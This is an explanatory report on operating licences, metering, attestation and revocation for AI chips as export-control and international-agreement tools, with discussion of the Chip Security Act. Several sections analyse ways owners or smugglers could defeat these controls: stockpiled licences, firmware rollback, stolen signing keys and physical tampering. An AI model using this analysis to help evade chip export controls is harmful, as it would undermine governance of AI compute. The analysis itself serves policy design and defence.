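CNAS recommends introducing the licences in stages. Manufacturers could start with a firmware update for chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show lasting signs of tampering that an inspector could spot. The final stage would make tampering so difficult that inspections would matter less. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years.

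### A licence for an amount of work

RAND, a US research institute, described a similar scheme called offline licensing in a 2024 paper with Gabriel Kulp as lead author. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle.

1. The owner gets a licence for a stated amount of computing.
2. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it keeps in memory that the owner cannot change.
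3. The meter counts the work the chip does.
4. When the amount runs out, the throttle slows the chip or shuts it down until the owner loads another licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its full performance. Ten thousand unlicensed chips could then do about as much work as a hundred licensed ones.

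The meter could count hours, energy, multiplications or the data that the chip moves to and from memory. AI chips already have counters for several of these, which help programmers find faults and code that runs slowly. Users can reset these counters, but a licence needs counters that the owner cannot reset.

The meaning of expiry also depends on what the meter counts. A licence for 30 calendar days ends on a known date, as a certificate does, but one for a set number of multiplications ends when the chip has done them, which could be next week or in several years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the second kind for a worldwide "pause button" on AI development. Each chip would have a budget of arithmetic operations, and its owner could receive new licences over a network or on physical media.

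### Licences in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of offline licensing that manufacturers might add to existing chips with a firmware update.

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator signs a licence containing that number, a licence number and a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
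3. When the chip starts up, or has used up its last licence, it looks for another in its memory. It checks the signature and the identity number, and accepts only a licence number higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the clock cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

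Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in about 7.7 days. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely approximate hours of use, which makes the rules simple.

The chip needs three security features for this. It must refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. It must also refuse older signed versions, since the owner could otherwise reinstall one that lacks the licence check. And it needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot alter. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has all three, but Petrie could not tell how much of its protected memory was free.

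A chip's free memory can limit the number of licences it can use. Petrie suggests recording used licences by burning fuses in the chip, which can't be restored, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and burns one for each licence, the licences must last more than 18 days on average for the chip to work for five years. Shorter licences would give the regulator closer control, but the chip would run out of fuses sooner.

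Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, so the update could be ready within a year. But it would have to be installed on chips already sold, and an owner who plans to break the rules has no reason to install it. He suggests that governments could require the update, or that owners without it could lose their warranty or their easy access to future chips. Neither measure would reach chips that smugglers already have.

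### Thousands of switches in one chip

The firmware design relies on a single check, and Petrie acknowledged that a physical attack on the hardware might defeat it. His 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each one controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data.

1. When the chip is switched on, each block sets its allowance to zero and generates a nonce.
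2. The chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, the party that decides whether the chip may run.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce.
4. Each block checks that its licence matches its nonce, using a public key built into the circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

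An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks hold only public keys, so they contain no secret to steal. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100.

The authoriser would have to sign a very large number of licences, however. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. This comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled more queries per second than that at its peak, but mostly with stored answers. The authoriser could not reuse stored licences, because each licence must match a new nonce.

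Each exchange would also send about 10 kB of data out of the chip. Petrie notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry that these messages could carry secrets.

### Measuring when a licence ends

A chip can enforce a licence's expiry by comparing the end date with a protected clock, counting the work it has done, or using a nonce to start a timer. The method determines what the chip has to store and what its owner can gain by switching the chip off or reusing an old licence.

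| | Protected clock | Counter of work done | Nonce with a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the chip store while it is off? | The correct time | The last licence number, and the remaining allowance if it is to survive | Nothing that changes |
| What does a power cut do? | Nothing, if the clock has a working battery | Wipes out the remaining allowance, unless the chip has saved it | Ends the licence |
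| What does replaying an old licence achieve? | Nothing after the end date | Nothing, if the record of used licences is intact | Nothing, because the nonce has changed |

A licence most resembles a certificate when the chip has a protected clock. The chip then does not need a record of used licences, because presenting a licence again does not change its end date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the desirable features of a "guarantee processor", an extra processor that would check what the AI chip is doing from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

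Such a clock is hard to build. The clocks in ordinary computers often go wrong by accident, and the owner of a smuggled chip would gain by slowing one down. O'Gara and colleagues want a clock that stays accurate when the temperature or power supply changes, with a battery inside the enclosure to keep it running during shipping and storage. If the battery runs out, the chip loses track of the date. The safe response is to treat every licence as expired, but then a flat battery can stop an honest owner's chip.

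A chip that counts its work does not need to know the date, but it must prevent its owner from restoring an earlier state of its memory. Otherwise it would accept the same licence again and again. Saving the remaining allowance is also difficult, because the number changes constantly and frequent writing wears out flash memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the allowance about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a last save when the power fails.

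Petrie's firmware avoids this difficulty by discarding the rest of the licence whenever the chip loses power. The owner therefore loses part of a licence at every restart. If the chip records licences with fuses, each restart also uses up another fuse, so a chip with 100 spare fuses that restarted every week would run out in less than two years.

With a nonce, the chip needs neither the date nor a permanent record. It creates a random number (the nonce), starts a timer and accepts only a licence for that number. If the timer starts when the chip creates the nonce, the owner gains nothing by holding the licence back. Petrie's security blocks count operations instead of time, so a chip that is on but idle keeps its allowance, whereas a true timer would continue to run down.

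The drawback is that every restart requires a new exchange with the authoriser. After a power cut, none of a data centre's chips would work until new licences arrived. At an isolated site, somebody might have to carry the nonces out and the licences back in on a storage device.

### How long a diverted chip keeps working

Suppose a licence allows 720 chip-hours, which is 30 days of continuous use, and somebody diverts the chip after 240. If the chip tracks its use and keeps the count when powered off, 480 chip-hours remain.

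The owner may also have stockpiled licences. Three unused licences for the same chip raise the total to 480 + 3 × 720 = 2,640 hours, or 110 days of continuous use. If the chip runs only half the time, those hours last 220 days. A smuggler could leave the chip on a shelf for a year and still have all 2,640 hours.

More generally, if each licence allows L hours and the owner has s more in stock, a chip diverted t hours into its current licence can work for another

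(L − t) + sL hours.

If a chip is equally likely to be diverted at any point in its current licence, it will keep working for an average of L/2 + sL hours afterwards, where L is the length of a licence in hours and s is the number of licences in stock. With 720-hour licences and three in stock, the average is 2,520 hours, and the stored licences account for six sevenths of it. Shortening the licences would do little to reduce this time if the regulator let owners store more of them.

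The result also depends on how the chip measures the licence. The table assumes that the smuggler has to switch the chip off to move it and, for the clock, that the stored licences cover the next three 30-day periods.

| How the chip measures the licence | Working hours left | When the chip must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Protected clock | Up to 2,640 | 110 days after the diversion |
| Counter that saves the remaining allowance | 2,640 | When it has used the hours |
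| Counter that loses the remaining allowance | Up to 2,160 | When it has used the hours |
| Nonce with a timer | 0 | Immediately |

If a licence expires by the clock, days in transit count towards its term, and running the chip half the time halves the work it can do under the licence without making the licence last longer. With a nonce, an owner cannot store licences for later, because each licence works only with a number the chip has already generated. In Petrie's 2025 design, an owner might still build up a large allowance by renewing early, but the authoriser would see the requests and could refuse them.

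The nonce design is less effective if nobody moves the chips. A country that leaves an agreement can keep them switched on, and they will work until their current allowance runs out. In the example, that would be another 480 hours, or 20 days.

Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that the regulator issue more licences to a chip only after the chip proves it has used its old ones. The proof is by attestation, a signed report on the chip's own state. This limits stockpiling but cannot safely eliminate it. If regulators want honest data centres to keep running through a ten-day failure of the licensing service, every chip must always have at least ten days of permission left, and a diverted chip may have that much too. Choosing how long OCSP answers stayed valid involved the same trade-off.

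### How close the designs are to working

Parts of these systems already exist. The H100 checks its firmware's signature and can sign attestations. Intel On Demand lets customers buy licences to unlock functions in Intel's server processors. This shows that hardware licences can work commercially, but a customer who bypassed Intel's lock would only avoid a fee, whereas a government that bypassed an operating licence might gain a military advantage.

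In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a way to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model with the security module of an Intel processor, according to a Wired article that CNAS (2024) excerpted. It controlled access to the model, not the operation of the chip.

Surveys of the field rate complete systems as much less advanced.

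- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, gives "medium" feasibility, with a development time of two to five years, to flexible hardware mechanisms that could enforce licences. A secure processor next to the AI chip might take only a couple of years, because it does not require a new AI chip.
- Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give hardware mechanisms for monitoring or restricting chips their lowest rating for readiness. It means that a technology lacks even functional prototypes and that important parts of it are still undefined.
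- Ansari rates licensing, on-chip metering and embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, which means that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. He considers a version of licensing based on existing security features achievable sooner, though not one that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. He gives remote disablement the same technical rating, but calls it politically speculative.

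The first two ratings are compatible because "medium" is a judgement about what engineers could build within a few years, while "low" describes what they have now. The surveys are not independent, since Scher worked on two of them and Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' rating as evidence. They agree partly because they assess the same small group of proposals.

If chip companies had started at once, CNAS's shortest estimate, 18 months, would have ended in mid-2025. In April 2026 Ansari was still using the full range of 18 months to four years, followed by another four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. On that schedule, licences would cover most of the chips that matter five and a half to eight years after companies begin serious work.

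### Weaknesses that security engineers see

An operating licence has to work even when the attacker is the chip's owner and has the chip in a laboratory, whereas most chip security protects owners from outsiders. O’Gara and colleagues warn that existing security components were not built for this and need new testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that most high-performance chips seem to be designed without important precautions, such as inviting leading outside experts to attack them. Fixing a flaw discovered later could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

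Chris Rohlf, a security engineer, compares the proposals to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music. Rohlf (2024) argues that the effort needed to defeat such a system must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. If an attacker has to spend weeks on every chip, unlocking 10,000 of them is impractical. But an attacker who finds a single software flaw may be able to unlock all of them with little extra effort. Manufacturers also cannot easily repair chips that an adversary already has.

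Petrie's firmware design is exposed to such flaws. If one version has a vulnerability, chips that never receive a later version remain vulnerable. An expiring licence can help if the issuer requires proof of an update before renewing it, but not if the flaw lets the owner bypass the licence.

Petrie's security blocks meet Rohlf's test better for physical attacks, since the attacker has to repeat the work thousands of times on each chip, but they do not meet it for a mistake in the block's design, which every copy shares. He therefore recommends using several independently designed kinds of block, including some that do not rely on random numbers and some that do not use cryptography.

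Ansari compares three places to put the meter. Existing performance counters are the cheapest option but the easiest to tamper with. A separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole scheme depends on it. Security blocks spread the risk across the chip, but no single barrier encloses them. He suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules, where data-centre operators cooperate, and using the enclosed processor for international agreements.

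How strong the protection must be depends on the owner. CNAS distinguishes three situations, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In the first, owners would spend little on an attack and would be very afraid of discovery, so firmware licences may be enough. In the second, they would spend a lot, but only if they could keep it secret, so inspections can deter them. In the third and most difficult, they would spend a great deal and would not mind being caught, so only the chip's own defences can hinder them. Petrie designed his security blocks mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats resisting an open attack by a state as a more ambitious goal.

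Stronger defences can also harm honest owners. Some designs would erase a chip's keys or physically destroy the chip if sensors detected tampering. If each chip gave one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day, and might lose a chip each time. O'Gara and colleagues therefore insist that false alarms be extremely rare.

Rohlf also stresses that licences must cover every chip powerful enough to matter, because buyers who want to avoid licensing will choose chips without it. Manufacturers are already selling unlicensed chips in large numbers, and China is investing heavily in making its own. It helps a little that companies tend to replace AI chips every few years, since each new generation can fix the security flaws in the last one and attackers then have to start again.

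Finally, anyone who stole the issuer's private key could sign unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. In his firmware design, the manufacturer could replace a compromised public key with an update, at least on chips whose owners installed it. In the security blocks, the key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it. If somebody destroyed every copy of the matching private key, no one could issue another licence for those chips, and they would stop working permanently.

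## Expiry or revocation for each credential in an AI chip

An AI chip may depend on three signed credentials: a device certificate to prove its identity, firmware signed by the manufacturer, and an operating licence. Any of these can become unsafe to accept earlier than planned, because somebody may extract the chip's private key, find a security hole in its firmware or smuggle the chip abroad.

The choice between expiry and revocation depends on who checks the credential, whether that party wants the check to work, and whether it has a clock and a network connection.

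| | Device certificate | Firmware signature | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks it? | A remote party, such as a customer renting the chip | The chip, when it starts up | The chip, while it runs |
| Who could interfere with the check, and would they want to? | The remote party controls it and wants it to work | The owner, who may want to keep old firmware | The owner, who may have lost the right to use the chip |
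| Is there a reliable clock? | Yes | Usually not at start-up | Only if the designers add one |
| Is there a connection? | Usually | Not at start-up | Only if the owner allows one |

### How a chip proves what it is

Suppose a company rents an AI chip in somebody else's data centre to run a secret model. Before sending the model, it wants to know that it is dealing with a genuine chip and not with software that imitates one and copies whatever arrives. It can find out by attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a system in which software on the rented machine collects evidence about the hardware and sends it to a remote verifier. The verifier releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts the model, only if the evidence is acceptable. For the AI chip, the process works roughly like this:

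1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chain leads up to Nvidia's own root.
2. When a customer wants to use the chip, the verifier sends it a nonce.
3. The chip computes hashes of the firmware and settings it is running. It signs a report that contains these measurements and the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the certificates up to Nvidia's root, the signature on the report and the nonce. An old report would contain the wrong nonce.
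5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of the measurements it should expect for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
6. If everything matches, the verifier releases the secret.

A thief who extracts the private key from one chip can make any number of imitations pass step 4, because the chip's certificate is genuine. Nvidia then has to revoke that certificate.

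Expiry would do little to stop a thief who has copied a chip's private key. A chip normally keeps the same key for life, so a renewed certificate would be for the same key and the thief could use that too. An end date within the chip's working life would also risk a failure like the one that hit Google's Chromecasts. A device certificate should therefore outlast the device, and verifiers should check for revocation.

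### How Nvidia checks device certificates

Let's Encrypt has closed its OCSP service, but Nvidia runs one for its chips. Nvidia's *API Documentation* includes a sample response from September 2024 that is valid for exactly 24 hours. According to *GPU Claims*, Nvidia's list of the results its verification software reports, the software sends a nonce with its query and checks that the response contains it. It does this for the chip's own certificates and for those that authenticate the lists of expected measurements.

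*GPU Claims* lists no separate result for an unanswered OCSP query. But in version 2, the software accepts the signature on the expected measurements only if the OCSP check passes for every certificate in the chain, which rules out soft-fail. When an engineer tried to attest an H200 chip on an isolated network, attestation failed when the OCSP query timed out. Nvidia's software therefore appears to hard-fail, at least by default. Version 3 reports the OCSP status, the nonce check and the certificate's expiry date separately, so customers can more easily set their own rules. Both versions include a warning if Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, a temporary form of revocation.

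Hard-fail suits this case much better than it suited browsers. The customer would suffer from accepting a fake chip, so it has no reason to skip the check. A dishonest data-centre operator can block the query but gains nothing, because the customer then doesn't send its secret. An accidental failure delays new jobs, but jobs that already have their secrets can continue. The error will probably be seen by an engineer who chose to use attestation, rather than by a hotel guest who may blame the browser.

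Nvidia also has far fewer queries to answer than a large CA. If ten million chips each attested once a day, with ten queries each time, Nvidia's servers would receive about 1,160 queries a second, less than a tenth of the load on Let's Encrypt's own servers in early 2025. Nvidia can therefore sign a new answer for each nonce, which Let's Encrypt could not easily have done.

The system still has some of OCSP's weaknesses. Nvidia can learn which chip somebody is attesting and when. Even a customer that runs the verification software itself depends on Nvidia, because the software gets the expected measurements and the certificate status from Nvidia's service, as Intel explains in its guide to attesting these chips. An outage of that service could delay new work in many data centres at once.

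The sample command in Nvidia's documentation also turns the nonce off. Anyone who copied it into their own checks could receive a saved "good" answer for up to a day after Nvidia revoked a chip.

The certificate of the server that signed the sample answer creates a longer exposure. It was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, and contained a marker meaning that verifiers should not check whether Nvidia had revoked it. This marker is a standard way to avoid an endless chain of checks, but it meant that a thief with the server's key could have signed "good" answers for revoked chips until the certificate expired. The OCSP standard suggests giving such certificates a very short lifetime. Frequent renewal would be easy here, since the server is online and its operator wants to keep it working.

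### A list of every revoked chip

A verifier could avoid the query altogether by keeping a list of revoked chips. Suppose there are ten million chips, of which 10,000 are revoked. By the formula for the smallest possible list, it would take up about

10,000 × (log₂ 1,000 + 1.44) ≈ 114,000 bits,

or 14 kB. Firefox's list of revoked website certificates is nearly 300 times as large.

Chip makers would not need to compress the list. The serial number in Nvidia's sample has 16 hexadecimal digits, or 8 bytes, so 10,000 of them come to 80 kB. An ordinary CRL, at about 35 bytes per entry, would be 350 kB. If a serious flaw forced the manufacturer to revoke a million of the ten million chips, the compressed list would still be only about 590 kB. Revoked chips would stay on the list much longer than website certificates do, because chip certificates hardly ever expire, but the list would still be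 small enough to avoid the web's problem of scale.

With such a list, the manufacturer would not learn which chips a customer was checking. The operator of an isolated data centre could bring in a new copy on a storage device every week, and its verifier could reject all chips if the list was more than, say, ten days old.

Knowing which chips belong on the list is harder. The owner of a chip may not notice that somebody has extracted its key, although a verifier might become suspicious if the same chip seemed to be in two data centres at once. A manufacturer also cannot revoke the certificates of smuggled chips without knowing which chips are missing. At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. Huang "could not, or would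 not" tell them, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Revoking a device certificate also does not stop the chip from working. It only matters to people who check the chip's attestation, and a smuggler who trains models on their own chips does not need to check it.

### Firmware that outlives its signer's certificate

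Customers check a chip's identity from outside, but the chip checks its own firmware. Before the operating system can communicate with an Nvidia chip, a built-in component called the root of trust verifies that the firmware is authentic and that the device's owner has not tampered with it (Red Hat, 2026). At that point the chip has no connection and often no reliable clock.

Expiry is a poor fit for firmware-signing certificates, even if the chip's clock is right. Suppose a manufacturer signs firmware in 2027 with a certificate that expires in 2028. If chips enforced that date, every chip with that firmware would stop working at its first restart after the certificate expired. Ericsson's customers had a similar failure in 2018. If chips ignore the date, as most PCs do, someone who steals the signing key can keep using it for years.

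Software developers can avoid this choice with a timestamped signature.

1. The developer signs the software and sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping service.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the two together.
3. The developer distributes the software with the signature, the certificate and the timestamp.
4. A computer that receives the software checks that the time in the timestamp falls within the certificate's dates. It can accept the software long after the certificate has expired.

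A thief who steals the key after the end date cannot get a timestamp from before that date. If the thief steals the key earlier, verifiers can reject signatures made after the theft and keep accepting older ones, but only if someone tells them when the theft happened. Szalachowski and colleagues proposed a similar approach for compromised CAs.

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, takes this idea much further. A developer logs in with an existing account and receives a ten-minute certificate for a key that the developer's computer has just created. The computer signs the software, records the signature in a public log and discards the key, so nobody can steal it later. Users can still verify the signature years afterwards. The software keeps working after the certificate expires, because the expiry limits only what the key can sign.

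A timestamp shows when somebody signed the firmware, but not whether it is safe. If researchers find a security hole in 2028, firmware from 2027 still has a valid signature and timestamp. The chip therefore needs a version counter, which permanently records the lowest version it will accept and works even if the chip doesn't know the date. Suppose version 6 has the hole and version 7 repairs it. When the owner installs version 7, the chip raises its minimum to 7 and will never load version 6 again.

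The counter does not help if someone steals the signing key, because the thief can give malicious firmware a higher version number. To prepare for this, a manufacturer can build several public keys into the chip and let a signed update disable one of them by burning a fuse. A chip with four keys could lose three and still accept new firmware. The chip would still need these spare keys if it used timestamps, because it would also have to trust the time-stamping service's key, and a thief with both keys could backdate any firmware.

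Raising the counter and disabling a key are both forms of revocation, so the message has to reach the chip. That is usually easy if the owner is a possible victim. Langley made an exception for signed software because an attacker who can deliver a bad program often cannot block the victim's connection. The exception does not cover an owner who prefers version 6, perhaps because its security hole lets them disable a licence check, and who can simply not install version 7.

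A remote party can put pressure on that owner because the attestation report shows which firmware the chip is running. A verifier can refuse to send secrets to a chip with version 6, and a licence issuer can refuse to renew its licence. Nvidia's software already checks whether Nvidia has revoked the certificates that authenticate its lists of expected measurements. By revoking one, Nvidia might be able to withdraw its approval of a firmware version wherever customers require attestation. An owner who needs nothing from others could ignore this, unless the chip also needed a licence.

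### What dependence on renewal would cost

An expiring licence works even if the chip's owner does not cooperate, because the permission ends unless the issuer renews it. But the issuer may also fail to renew it because it has broken down, been hacked or decided to punish the owner for unrelated reasons, and the chip cannot distinguish these cases from a legitimate refusal.

An outage at the issuer is the simplest of these problems. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and data centres renew after 20, leaving ten days to spare. If renewal dates are spread evenly and the issuer cannot sign anything for two weeks, a fifth of all chips stop. A company training one large model on thousands of chips working in step might have to pause the whole job. A website can switch to another CA during an outage, but a chip accepts licences only from the issuer whose public key its maker built in.

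Longer terms reduce this risk. With 90-day licences renewed after 60 days, a two-week outage would not stop any chips. But a diverted chip would then keep working for an average of 60 days, compared with 20 for the shorter licence, even if the smuggler had not stockpiled other licences.

A grace period at reduced speed is a better compromise. Suppose a chip runs at half speed for 30 days after its licence ends, and almost stops after that. An honest data centre keeps half its capacity during a long outage. A smuggler gains the equivalent of 15 days of full-speed work, half as much as from extending the licence by 30 days. The company's engineers would also notice the slowdown while there was still time to act, whereas they could miss an expiry date that nobody had written down.

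Theft and coercion need a different remedy. If one organisation holds the signing key, anyone who steals it can license every smuggled chip, and a government can order the organisation to license its friends or cut off its opponents. Having several signers, as Petrie suggests, makes this harder, but the number of signatures required matters a great deal. Suppose there are three signers and each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

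| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Signers who must refuse in order to stop a chip | Time when no licences are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 3% |

Requiring all three signers gives the best protection against theft but the worst against a signer's refusal. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise if the signers are independent. Three companies in the United States would not be independent, because one government could give orders to all of them.

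None of this helps an owner if the signers jointly decide to cut it off. The licence is meant to allow exactly that, which is why buyers fear it. A contract could list the permitted grounds for refusal, but a foreign buyer might doubt that a court in the issuer's country would enforce it against its own government. Long licence terms at least give the owner time to negotiate or buy other chips.

Nvidia rejected the whole idea in August 2025 in a statement headed "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that a control built into the hardware would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

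The first argument applies more strongly to a remote off switch than to an expiring licence. A hacker who found such a switch could turn off chips immediately. In the example above, disabling the licensing service would not stop any chip unless the hacker kept it down for at least ten days, and the issuer could use that time to restore it. Still, the licence check adds code and circuitry that could contain mistakes.

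The argument about trust is harder to answer. To its owner, a chip that stops unless a foreign organisation renews its licence has a kill switch, even if a slow one. Buyers also have few ways to check what the mechanism can do. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of the confidential-computing system that includes Nvidia's attestation, found that Nvidia had published some components but kept most closed, either inside the chip or as programs without source code. A buyer would have to take Nvidia's word that a licence check did only what the contract described. Some buyers would choose chips without a licence check, as Rohlf warned, and the licences would then control fewer of the chips that matter.

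The case for expiry is strongest when the seller's government would otherwise block the export, because the buyer may reasonably prefer a chip with an expiring licence to no chip. The case is weakest for buyers in allied countries who can already buy freely and would gain nothing in return for the risk.

### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act, the leading proposal in the United States, would require location checks but not operating licences. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

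Supporters and critics describe the bill differently. An early text on the House Select Committee on China's website defines a "chip security mechanism" as almost any protective feature in software, firmware or hardware, which could include an operating licence. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area).

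The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic, points out that the bill would also order the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or shut it off. Both descriptions can be correct, since the government can study a kill switch without requiring one. But the study helps explain why the clause has not reassured the industry.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. The bill's sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, later tried to attach chip security provisions to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms.

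Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, lists three ways of checking a chip's location under the bill as drafted: inspections of the data centre, attestations by the company and signals from the chip itself. An attestation here is a company's formal statement about where its chips are, not a signed report produced by a chip.

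Timing signals is the most demanding way to check a chip's location. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip and not from a computer left behind in its place. These checks therefore depend on device certificates, and on revoking a chip's certificate when somebody extracts its key.

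A chip that failed the check would keep working. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the exporter would have to tell the Commerce Department if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that somebody had tampered with its tracking. People would then have to find the chip or punish the company that lost it. A smuggler can block the signal, just as an attacker can block a browser's revocation check, but here the missing signal may alert the exporter.

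In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could certainly meet them, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account.

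The smuggling scandal at Nvidia has improved the bill's chances. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip security bills for their version of the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of such measures on 3 December. On the same day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called The Alliance for Secure AI. He estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass.

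McGuire was more confident on 5 December, and thought Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, both without needing a chip to check anything.

Since 16 November 2026, the government has also required a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The licence permits a sale, and the chip does not store or check it. If an exporter obtains a licence by deception, the government can revoke it, but chips already exported will keep working.

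### Licences between rival countries

An international agreement would need more than one country to trust the mechanism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival blocs of countries could use chips with guarantee processors. In the verification-based agreements it describes, the chips would report what they had done, and governments would decide how to respond. In the ruleset-based agreements, the chips would enforce agreed rules themselves. Governments could add enforcement at their own discretion to either kind, for instance by refusing to renew licences.

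Each bloc would first suspect the chip's design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect similar doubts about any chip that one side designs alone. They suggest open designs, detailed international reviews or a new design that the countries develop together.

Alternatively, each bloc could build the protection for the other's chips, so that both want to make it strong. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the tamper-resistant enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, because one bloc might hide a flaw in the operating licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

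They propose instead that every chip could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differ. Neither side could then secretly permit something the agreement forbids. They think buyers could accept the extra cost, for example if the security features made up 10 per cent of a chip's price instead of 5.

This arrangement protects against wrongly granting permission, but not against wrongly refusing it. If either processor can lock the chip by disagreeing, each bloc can stop the other's computers. Licences that need a signature from both blocs have the same problem. If one signature is enough, each bloc can license its own chips without the other's consent, so the licence no longer lets either bloc restrain the other. Adding a neutral third signer and requiring any two of the three signatures would avoid both problems, but only if the blocs could find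 a signer they both trusted.

Aarne and Petrie also apply expiry to the rules that chips enforce. A group of approvers would have to agree on each update, and each update would expire after a limited time so that everyone had to stay up to date. In case the approvers can't agree on the next update, the proposal includes longer lifetimes and a baseline set of rules for the chips to fall back on. A chip with a baseline can keep doing permitted work when an update expires, so a missed renewal is much less dangerous than under a licence that stops the chip.
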